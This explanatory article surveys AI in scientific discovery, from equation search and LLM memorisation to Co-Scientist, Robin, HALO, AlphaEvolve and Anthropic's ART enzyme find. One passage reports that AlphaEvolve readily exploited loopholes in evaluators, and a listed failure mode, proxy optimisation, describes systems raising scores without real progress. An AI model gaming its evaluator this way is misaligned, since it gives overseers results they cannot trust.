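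Noise in the data can prevent a program from finding the right formula. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) introduces a method that recovered 74.1% of the Feynman equations from perfect data, but only 0.9% when the researchers added random errors about a thousandth the size of a typical value. The drop is extreme because the method looks for exact formulas. Programs that look for a close fit tolerate noise better, but they may add extra terms that describe the measurement errors instead of the thing measured.

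### Equation search with language models

An evolutionary program treats temperature and pressure as just two columns of numbers. A language model has been trained on a lot of scientific writing, so it can suggest formulas that suit the subject.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues describe several ways to use this knowledge in *LLM-SRBench* (2025). In one system, LLM-SR, a language model writes candidate formulas as short computer programs with the constants left blank. An ordinary numerical method fills in the constants and measures the error, and the best candidates go into the next prompt as examples to improve on. In another, LaSR, a language model describes in words what the successful formulas have in common, and these descriptions guide PySR's search. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a candidate written as a program can also contain conditions or call a numerical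 solver, so it can express relationships that would be awkward to write as a single formula.

The same knowledge makes these systems hard to test, because the model may have memorised the answer. When Shojaee and colleagues gave a language model the Feynman equations, its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which looks more like recall than gradual search. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), another model exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations, which also suggests a good deal of recall.

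Shojaee and colleagues therefore built 239 problems that a model could not answer by reciting a textbook. In 111 of them, they rearranged a known equation to solve for a different quantity. Rearranging Kepler's law this way would give the distance, *a* = *T*²ᐟ³, instead of the period. In the other 128, they added an invented but plausible term to a known equation. For example, an equation for the speed of a chemical reaction might include the term *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴), where *A* is a concentration. The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations. These tests used small models that are now old, but *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) still reports single-digit percentages for the methods it compared on this benchmark.

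Finding an unfamiliar equation doesn't necessarily require scientific knowledge, however. Yao, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026), using a slightly different version of the benchmark with 129 problems that contain invented terms. They built a fixed library of common building blocks, such as powers, exponentials and sines, with at most 60 candidates for each problem. A simple search repeatedly added whichever block reduced the error most, without any information about what the variables meant. On 77.7% of the problems, the resulting formula predicted nearly all the test values to within 1%. The same search achieved this on 49.8% of the problems when it used a language model's suggestions instead of the library, and on 77.3% when it used both.

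The language model's suggestions became valuable when the researchers left only powers and products in the library. The success rate fell to 27.5% with this reduced library, and adding the suggestions raised it to 58.1%. So a language model can supply what the library lacks, but a good score on this benchmark doesn't show that it did.

The experiment also shows how often different formulas fit equally well. The full library gave accurate predictions on 77.7% of the problems, but its formula had the right structure on only 19.8%. Strict judging lowers the second figure somewhat, but most of the accurate formulas were probably still not the ones that had generated the data.

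Some newer tests let AI agents experiment in worlds with altered physical laws. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench, which has 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics. In one task, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents place test particles in simulated worlds with unusual forces and watch how the particles move.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines and gave them to 14 language models, each with a programming environment and up to 30 turns. They first measured recall by asking each model for the best published formula without showing it any data. All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 problems, and none recalled it for 46.

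In one part of the test, the models searched real scientific data for better formulas. On the researchers' scale, 50 means matching the best published formula on held-out data and 100 means perfect prediction. GPT-6, the strongest model, averaged 51. It beat the published formula on 59% of the problems where no model could recall that formula, and on 36% of those where every model could. Memory therefore cannot explain these improvements. Obscure published formulas probably left more room for improvement.

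In the other part, the researchers changed each published law, usually by adding terms, and let the models collect data from a simulator that followed the new version. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the problems, and in 39% of those whose published formula no model knew, which is discovery at least on a small scale. The average across all 14 models was about 12%. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, every model found the familiar formula but not the complete altered one.

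A better fit to the data was also a poor sign that a formula made scientific sense. The researchers checked each formula against requirements from the scientific literature, such as how it should behave at extreme values. When two models produced formulas for the same problem and one fitted the data better, that formula met more of the requirements only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. One nuclear physics formula fitted best because it included a resonance peak that does not exist.

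The models often found good formulas and then failed to choose them. When GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own answers, 60% of its choices were worse than another of the five on fit, scientific validity or both, and better on neither. GPT-6 lost much less through poor choices in a related test that measured only fit. For now, choosing among candidates seems a good use of a domain expert's time. A nuclear physicist who knows there is no resonance at a certain energy can immediately reject a formula that includes one, however well it fits.

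### Building a model from readable parts

Another approach is to give each part of a model a meaning before training starts, so that much less needs translating afterwards. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues did this in *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), the final version of which was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

Physicists at Emory University studied dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with floating specks of dust, found in Saturn's rings and in the space between stars. In their laboratory, they floated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions 200 times a second. Ions stream past each sphere and leave a positively charged wake beneath it. This wake can pull on a lower sphere without an equal pull in return, so the forces between two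 spheres are not always equal and opposite, as forces usually are.

The team did not know the force law, but they knew its general shape:

acceleration = forces from the other spheres + force from the surroundings − drag.

The researchers trained a small neural network for each of the three terms and gave it only the inputs on which that term could depend. For example, the network for the forces between spheres received the horizontal distance between two spheres, their heights and a size label for each. It did not receive the pair's horizontal position, so it had to learn a law that was the same everywhere in the horizontal plane. Heavier spheres float lower, so each sphere's average height served as its size label.

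In all five experiments, the model explained more than 99% of the variation in the spheres' horizontal acceleration on data it had not trained on. Individual networks could still be wrong, because an error in one term can cancel an error in another. The physicists therefore calculated each sphere's mass twice, once from the drag and once from the forces between spheres. The two sets of masses agreed closely.

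They then used the networks to check two common assumptions. In the simplest theory, a sphere's charge is proportional to its diameter, and so to its mass to the power 1/3. A sphere eight times as heavy as another is twice as wide and should carry twice the charge. In the experiments, the power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. At 0.80, the heavier sphere would carry more than five times the charge.

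Physicists had also usually assumed that the screening length, roughly the distance over which the plasma hides one sphere's charge from another, depends only on the plasma. The team found that it also grows with the size of the spheres, and was almost three times as long for a large pair as for a small pair.

To check whether their method had created these results, the physicists simulated spheres that obeyed the old assumptions. The method recovered the masses and charges correctly, although the wakes made its estimate of the screening length 35% too short. The departures from the old charge rule are therefore probably real, but nobody has explained them. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are an obvious possible cause, but they should make the power smaller than 1/3, and the method found a larger one.

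Readable parts still need interpretation. To get charges and screening lengths, the team fitted the network's force to a standard formula for electrical repulsion in a plasma, and the fit was slightly but systematically wrong. The "screening length" is therefore a number in an approximate formula, and part of its dependence on size may come from the wakes. The model's design also prevents it from representing a force that three spheres produce together but no two of them produce. Its high accuracy suggests that any such force was small here. Later work has tried to turn forces into formulas. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026) applies a form of equation search to simulated particles.

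Experts can also build rules into a network instead of an equation of motion. Gomes describes an example from materials science in *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). When researchers shine X-rays through a material, each kind of crystal in it produces its own pattern of peaks, and in a mixture these patterns overlap. Gomes and colleagues built a network whose internal numbers represent the kinds of crystal present and the spacing of their atoms. One part of the network uses the known physics of X-rays to rebuild the measured pattern from these numbers, while other parts enforce rules from thermodynamics. If the network picks the wrong crystals, the rebuilt pattern usually won't match the measured one.

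The system identified the crystals in a family of oxides of bismuth, copper and vanadium, which experts had been unable to do. Its answer was already a list of crystals, so chemists could read it directly. The list led to a mixture of three crystals that responded to light better than a leading single-crystal material, although researchers had assumed that mixing crystals makes such materials worse.

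### Naming what a model has found

Nobody can write down an equation for a face in advance. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan faced this difficulty when they studied how judges in North Carolina decide who stays in jail before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk the defendant poses.

Researchers trained a neural network to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant, using only the defendant's police photograph. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points. The photograph accounted for only about 3% of the variation in judges' decisions, but those decisions are hard to predict from any information, and that 3% was between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation.

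The network was using more than the features psychologists already knew about. Age, sex, race, skin tone and traits such as apparent trustworthiness together explained only 22% of the variation in its predictions. When people looked at pairs of photographs and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed, they were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

Attribution had pointed the knot theorists to three inputs, but it was little help here. When the economists tried it on a network that predicted age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a sharper map would have shown only where the important pixels were, not how they would have to change.

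So they trained an image generator on real photographs and used it to alter faces. It was a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another is trained to tell them from real ones. Newer techniques have since largely replaced this kind of generator. Starting from one artificial face, they changed it step by step in the direction that most increased the predicted chance of jail, using the generator to keep every step looking like a face. Without this restriction, the prediction changes but the image stops looking like a person. This produced a pair of faces as similar as possible except for whatever affects the prediction, whereas two real photographs would also differ in hundreds of irrelevant ways.

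Ludwig and Mullainathan paid independent participants to work out what the difference was. They were concerned that naming it themselves would be like taking an inkblot test, in which people see whatever is already on their minds. The participants looked at pairs of altered faces and guessed which one the network rated more likely to be jailed. With feedback, their accuracy rose from slightly better than chance to nearly 70%. They then described the difference in their own words. According to Bocconi University, more than 30% of them mentioned how "well groomed" the person looked.

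To test this name on real photographs, the economists had a separate group of people rate how well groomed each defendant was. The ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The economists then made new pairs of faces that differed in the prediction but not in grooming. This time participants named a second feature, which the economists called "heavy-faced", meaning a wider or rounder face.

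Both named features, grooming and heavy faces, also helped to predict judges' actual decisions. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. The difference for heavy faces was 7 points, also in the defendant's favour. Both effects remained after the economists accounted for demographics and the facial traits known from psychology. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either effect.

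A name can pass tests like these and still be slightly wrong. If well-groomed people also tend to have better lighting in their photographs, the output of a network that responds to lighting will correlate with ratings of grooming. The economists tested some other explanations and found that neither feature seemed to be merely a sign of drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran a laboratory experiment using imaginary cases with randomly altered photographs. Participants were more likely to jail the defendant when the face looked less groomed or less heavy. This is better evidence that appearance affects decisions, but the participants weren't judges, and the alterations may have changed something besides the named feature. Ludwig and Mullainathan present the two names as hypotheses for others to test.

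### Using a model to repair a theory

Sometimes scientists already have a readable theory and want to know what it leaves out. In psychology this is hard to find out because people are inconsistent. If a theory predicts that someone will choose A and she chooses B, the theory may be wrong, or she may have chosen almost at random.

Scientific regret minimisation uses an accurate but unreadable model to distinguish random choices from those a theory should have predicted. If the model predicts a choice that the theory misses, the choice was not random, and the theory has left something out. Researchers collect such cases, look for what they have in common, and change the theory to account for it. The method used to require a very large data set for each experiment, because researchers had to train the accurate model from scratch.

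Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, removed much of this work. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and further trained a general-purpose language model on the text. In all but one of the experiments they compared, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

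The researchers then used Centaur to study an experiment in which people choose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, give each product a positive or negative rating. Earlier researchers had considered three strategies people might use: counting the positive ratings, following the most reliable expert who rates the products differently, or adding up the ratings while giving more weight to the more reliable experts.

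To find another candidate, Binz and colleagues gave the data to a different language model, DeepSeek-R1. It generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. This strategy fitted the choices better than any of the original three. It scored 181.7 on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra adjustable numbers, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the strategy still left a lot unexplained.

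The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the tie-break theory did not. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had recommended it. Under the theory, people consider the experts' reliability only after a tie, so such a choice could only be a mistake.

The researchers therefore replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two strategies, counting experts and following the best one. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the two least reliable experts like product B. Counting gives A 1 point and B 2. To represent following the best expert, the researchers gave the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable, so A gets 1 point and B gets 0.375. If counting contributes 30% of the final score and following the best expert 70%, A has 1 point and B has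 about 0.86, so A is slightly more attractive. The repaired theory scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and can be stated in one sentence.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. This is hard to establish because, in the example, the average gives exactly the same scores as a single weighted sum in which the experts count for 1, 0.65, 0.475 and about 0.39. People using either method would make the same choices. The original weighted strategy did worse because it used different weights. Telling the two accounts apart would take other evidence, such as which ratings people look at first.

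The method also depends on why the accurate model succeeds. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices in the same session, so it might predict a choice from a habit unrelated to experts, such as repeatedly picking the product on the left. This is unlikely here because the missed cases share a common pattern. The repair still needs to be tested on new data, because it was devised from and scored on the same participants' choices.

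## How is the work divided between scientists and AI systems?

When Binz and colleagues revised their theory of how people choose between products, one language model proposed a strategy, another model identified the choices that the strategy failed to explain, and the researchers rewrote the strategy. Other teams divide the work differently. In any such project, scientists or AI systems have to frame the question, propose answers, select the ones worth pursuing, test them and interpret the results. Selection has become a separate task because an AI system can propose more answers in an afternoon than a laboratory can test in a year.

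### People write the scoring rule and the AI searches

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. One example is the largest number of balls that can touch another ball of the same size at once. The answer is 6 for coins on a table and 12 for balls in ordinary space. Nobody knows the answer in eleven dimensions, but a computer can quickly check a proposed arrangement by counting the balls and making sure that none overlap.

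AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better versions of a program the user writes. The user marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly prompts a language model with some of the better programs so far and their scores. The model suggests changes to the code, the evaluator scores the new version, and the result goes into a database that supplies later prompts. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program sometimes contains an idea that leads to a better one. LLM-SR searches for equations in much the same way.

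In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (square grids of numbers, here complex numbers) using 48 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen had shown how to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice to four-by-four matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

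In this arrangement, people frame the question by writing the evaluator, and a carelessly written one can ruin the search. If it ignores small rounding errors, for example, it may give the highest scores to balls that overlap slightly. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025. It was good at finding such loopholes, so they had to work hard to write evaluators it could not exploit.

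People also shaped the search for elliptic curves of high rank. Mathematicians do not know whether ranks have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches since August had raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Elkies started with a family of curves that nearly all have a fairly high rank, then looked for members with exceptionally high rank. Such a search first counts each curve's solutions for many small primes, the same counts that produced the murmurations, and only curves with unusually many solutions are searched thoroughly. The final check is easy here too, because 32 independent solutions prove that a curve's rank is at least 32.

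### The AI proposes and people select and test

No program can reliably score a proposed treatment for leukaemia, so scientists have to test it in a laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin use AI agents to generate and rank biomedical hypotheses for people to test. *Nature* published papers on both systems in 2026.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that run on Google's language model Gemini. A scientist gives the system a research goal in ordinary language, adds any constraints, and can contribute ideas or criticism along the way. One agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists. Another reviews the drafts using web searches and filters out ideas that seem new only because they are implausible. A third compares hypotheses in pairs,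 and a fourth revises them. A fifth looks for patterns in the results of these comparisons, and its conclusions guide the next round.

The comparisons form a tournament with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one hypothesis has a rating *d* points higher than another, its chance of winning should be

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent has about a 76% chance of winning the comparison. The winner then takes points from the loser. If at most 32 points can move, a common setting in chess, the favourite gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 if it is beaten. A hypothesis therefore reaches a high rating only by beating others that usually win.

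A language model judges this tournament, so the ratings measure how convincing a hypothesis is to a language model. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on them. Seven biomedical experts also set 15 difficult goals and supplied their own best guesses, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually received higher ratings than the experts' guesses. This is weak evidence because the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament. A separate test on 11 problems gave a fairer comparison, though it still relied on opinions. Experts who did not know which AI system had written which hypothesis gave Co-Scientist's the highest average marks for novelty and impact.

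For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs and drug combinations. Experts narrowed the list, and several of the proposed treatments selectively killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses realistic for patients. For liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, Co-Scientist proposed new treatment targets among the mechanisms that switch genes on and off. In experiments on small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue, scarring decreased and some liver cells regenerated.

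The third test had a known answer. Some pieces of DNA spread between bacteria by building a shell like the head of a virus. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London had found out how one such type reaches many different species, but they had not yet published the result. Asked the same question, Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation, that the shells join up with tails from different viruses, each of which can attach to different bacteria. The match is impressive, but the researchers had chosen a question that they knew had an interesting answer, and scientists normally have to choose without knowing that.

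Robin also interprets experimental results, a job that Co-Scientist leaves largely to people. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) entered the name of a disease into the system: dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test, and ranked the tests. The top-ranked test aimed to find drugs that make a layer of cells behind the retina clear away more debris from the light-sensitive cells. Robin then searched about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked in a tournament.

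The researchers tested the top five proposals. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used beads they had available, which glow after a cell swallows them. One drug, Y-27632, increased the uptake of beads. Robin recommended measuring how it changed the activity of the cells' genes. The researchers did so, and Robin's analysis of the data showed that a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells had become three times as active. In a second round, the researchers tested ten more drugs that Robin suggested. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

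In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, but when people analysed the data, they found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which cells to include and how brightly a cell must glow to count, and these choices can greatly change the result. For example, if 2% of untreated cells and 15% of treated cells pass a strict threshold, the increase is 7.5-fold. With a looser threshold, the figures might be 40% and 70%, a 1.75-fold increase. Robin can run an analysis ten times and look for a consensus, but this doesn't help if every run makes the same questionable choice.

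The key connection was already partly in the literature. One paper had reported that Y-27632 helps this type of cell clear debris, and other researchers had suggested the same class of drugs for the wet form of the disease. Robin added the link to the dry form. Arrowsmith searched for such links in the 1990s, but it could not design an experiment or analyse the results.

Ghareeb and colleagues describe Robin as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a candidate treatment in a cycle that includes laboratory work. But people chose the disease, decided how many candidates to test, worked out the detailed procedure and ran every experiment. Robin's analysis agent also relied heavily on instructions from domain experts. "Validate" may also overstate the result, because an effect on cells in a dish is only an early step towards a treatment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted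 Research* (2026) warns that people may mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery, and names both Robin and Co-Scientist in this context.

### Chemists and an AI work on the same candidates

Medicinal chemists usually start with a promising molecule, keep its core, and replace the fragments attached to it until the molecule has the properties they want. A change that improves absorption may make the molecule more toxic, so they have to balance several properties at once. In *HALO*, Jeon, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a system that shares this process between a chemist and an AI.

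In an initial study of existing tools, five chemists generated hundreds of variants with specialised AI, then sorted them by hand to see which fragments went with which improvements. Some asked ChatGPT or Gemini to find the patterns, but these models lost track of the constraints when the chemists tried to combine several changes. One chemist complained that a model "loses the big picture" while working on one edit.

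HALO supports each of these steps. A generative model produces variants, and the system groups them by which properties improved and which got worse. One group might contain molecules that are easier to absorb but more likely to damage the liver. A language model describes what the molecules in a group have in common and suggests which fragment to change to fix the weakness. It also suggests ways to combine changes from different groups. The chemist can accept a suggestion, watch the predicted properties change, and then edit the molecule by hand.

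Ten professional chemists with 8 to 15 years of experience tried HALO and a simpler version that used the same AI model but lacked the grouping and suggestions. They had 30 minutes with each and submitted seven molecules each time. Half used HALO first, so practice should not have favoured either version. The molecules submitted with HALO improved on an average of 3.16 of the four target properties, compared with 2.25 for the simpler version. They were also more varied, with an average structural similarity of 46% instead of 58%.

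But nobody made the molecules. A model predicted their properties, and HALO shows chemists scores from the same model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from molecules that the model scores too highly. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that only laboratory tests can settle this, and estimate the cost at about $2,500 per compound.

The division of work also changed during a session. The chemists pressed a button whenever they had a new idea that seemed worth pursuing, an average of 1.8 times per session. Before the first press, they generated an average of 9.1 molecules with AI and 3.3 by hand. Afterwards, they generated 1.4 with AI and 4.1 by hand, so the AI's share fell from about 73% to 26%. One chemist said the new idea was too hard to describe to the AI in enough detail. Several found that HALO kept offering too many suggestions once they knew what they wanted.

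Jeon and colleagues conclude that an AI should offer varied ideas early on and mostly follow instructions later. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from ten people in half-hour sessions, and the simpler version of the tool had no button. The chemists might have started editing by hand towards the end of a session whatever tool they used.

### Agents do everything between the brief and the laboratory

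In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a molecular biology result from about 950 agents running its language model Claude. People wrote the research brief at the start and did experiments at the end. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives figures from the company's preprint.

The agents were asked to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. On each task, one agent planned and carried out the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

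An agent made the main discovery during a detour, while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme's gene in a virus that infects bacteria. It noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before it wrote this up for people to read, it worked out how many repeats there were and looked for similar systems and earlier papers about them. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but the second gene and the row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats beside its gene appeared to be new. The team named the combination ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

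The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. CRISPR also has a row of repeats, and between them bacteria store the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats in ART produce distinct short pieces of RNA. In published data on one virus, these pieces made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function. The team has not shown that ART's enzyme is active or that it works on this RNA, and nobody has shown that ART can edit genes. In late October, Anthropic's page on the result still described the system's function as unknown.

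### Who discovered ART?

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Other scientists quickly disputed this, for several reasons.

Some thought the work fell short of a discovery. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that a biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding clusters of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes more positive views. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the result "genuinely intriguing". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said that the agent had used its own judgement about what mattered in the data, but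 that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

Another objection was that the announcement understated the human contribution. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Anthropic's scientists chose a type of enzyme that had already led to interesting finds, and a database to search for more. Such choices can contribute a lot to a discovery, as Elkies's choice of a family of curves did.

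The most serious dispute is about who saw the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation on a private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search drew on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

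Outsiders cannot settle this yet, because Mestre's work is unpublished. The two groups may have found the same thing independently, as Scheele and Priestley did with oxygen. With a language model, it is also unclear where its knowledge came from. Complete logs of the 949 sessions would show what the agents read and did during those 21.5 hours, but not what the model had learned beforehand.

People framed the question, agents found and described the pattern, agents and then people selected it, and people did the laboratory tests. Nobody has explained what ART is for. The claim that Claude noticed the pattern is therefore well supported, whether or not Claude noticed it first, but saying that Claude discovered a new enzyme system would also credit it with work that people did or that nobody has finished.

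### Other ways to classify the arrangements

The same five jobs make it possible to compare all the systems.

| System | Frames the question | Proposes | Selects | Tests | Interprets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | People, by writing an evaluator | AI | Evaluator | Evaluator | People |
| Co-Scientist | People | AI, with ideas from people | AI ranks, people choose | People | Mostly people |
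| Robin | People name a disease, AI chooses a mechanism | AI | AI ranks, people choose | People | AI, checked by people |
| HALO | People | Both | People | Predictive model | Both |
| Anthropic's agents | People, in one brief | AI | AI shortlists, people choose | People | Both, so far without an explanation |

In every row, people frame the question, at least in outline, and the AI makes proposals. In HALO, the chemist makes proposals too. The systems differ most in who interprets the results and in whether the test is a program or an experiment.

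Surveys published in 2026 classify such systems in other ways. Jedlička's typology is based mainly on the kind of AI, from specialised systems to agents. Many surveys are organised by stage of research, such as reading the literature, generating hypotheses and running experiments. In *Puzzles to Paradigms*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that classifying by stage is not enough, because the same task can need different kinds of cooperation depending on how settled the science is. They borrow three situations from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who wrote about the discovery of oxygen. In puzzle-solving, scientists agree on the goals and methods. In anomaly evaluation, they judge an unexpected or disputed finding. In paradigm-shift exploration, they look for new concepts and may not yet know what would count as success.

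Literature review tasks, for example, can require different things of an AI agent. If a chemist wants every published melting point for a compound, the agent mainly has to be thorough. If two papers disagree about whether a reaction happens at all, the agent also has to report the disagreement and the evidence on each side. A classification by research stage would group these tasks together.

Liang and colleagues also name five ways in which cooperation can fail:

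- In procedural drift, an agent departs from the agreed procedure, even though the final output looks right.
- In grounding substitution, plausible text takes the place of real evidence.
- In evaluative flattening, a single verdict hides genuine disagreement.
- In proxy optimisation, a system raises a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.
- In epistemic black-boxing, nobody can trace how the system reached its result.

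AlphaEvolve's loopholes are a clear case of proxy optimisation, and HALO's predicted scores carry the same risk. Liang and colleagues reviewed a selection of systems and coded them by judgement, so their list doesn't show how common each failure is. The list is still useful for understanding ART. The search began as puzzle-solving, with a clear brief and familiar methods. When an agent noticed the repeats, the task became anomaly evaluation, and the agent had to judge whether anyone had described them before. A literature search can show only that nobody has published a finding, so it can't settle Mestre's claim about unpublished work.

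A classification by jobs is probably the most practical for planning a project, because it shows where to put the experts. Kuhn's situations are more useful for deciding how closely the experts should watch. Neither shows how much a partnership gains over a person or an AI working alone, which has to be measured in experiments.

### Do specialised systems still have an advantage?

Most of the systems in the table run on general-purpose models, whereas the knot theorists in 2021 trained a network for a single task. General-purpose models have since taken over much of the reading, planning, coding and constructing of arguments. The specialised network gave experts a hint about the combinatorial invariance conjecture, and five years later a general-purpose model proved it.

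The systems that people build around general-purpose models can lose their value quickly. In early 2025, Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher ratings than those of the models it competed with, but Gottweis and colleagues noted that two new reasoning models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, did well with much less computing. Training had already given newer models some of the benefit that Co-Scientist got from debate and revision.

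The chemists whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed preferred specialised models for generating new molecules. One said that ChatGPT and Gemini might have potential, but that "for now, the results are not that promising." General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, but a specialised model still has a practical advantage because it has learned directly from large collections of molecular structures or measurements and, once trained, can evaluate thousands of candidates quickly and with little computation.

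In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (August 2026), researchers asked two versions of Claude to design binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Claude planned the work and ran specialised protein-design programs. In one setup, it had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of processor time, enough to run about 260 high-end AI chips the whole time. To make it harder for Claude to rely on remembered answers, the researchers included two new targets from recent design competitions and required it to check that its designs were original.

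eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports success on 14 of 15 targets. Adaptyv, the company that tested the proteins in its laboratory, judged that Claude had matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. This is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can do the work of a specialist who operates these programs. It is not evidence that the programs are unnecessary, because the score belongs to the combination. To separate the two contributions, someone would have to give the same model the same targets without the specialised programs, and give the programs to an ordinary user without the model.

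Which kind of AI is better therefore depends on the task. A general-purpose model is now usually better for writing proofs, searching the literature and planning experiments. A specialised model is still useful for predicting a physical property from large amounts of data, often as a tool that the general-purpose model runs. Some tasks need neither, as the simple library search for equations showed.

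Commercial products already follow this pattern. In Claude Science, Anthropic's research environment for scientists, a general-purpose agent coordinates specialist agents and has access to more than 60 ready-made skills and connections for fields such as genomics and chemistry. This may bring specialised models to more people, because an agent can write the code needed to use them. One of the chemists in the HALO study said that many of these models had great potential but were hard to use for researchers who could not write code.

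## Do experts and AI do better together than either does alone?

In the HALO experiment, chemists compared two versions of an AI tool. The experiment did not test chemists without AI or the AI without chemists, so its results cannot show whether they do better together than alone. Many other experiments, most of them outside science, have compared people, AI systems and teams that combine them.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

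Researchers call it human augmentation when a person does better with an AI than without it, and synergy when the team also does better than the AI alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, because a person can improve just by copying the answers of a better AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of those tasks.

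| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people judge hotel reviews and identify birds. People and AI together identified more birds than either could alone, but the AI would have judged the hotel reviews better on its own.

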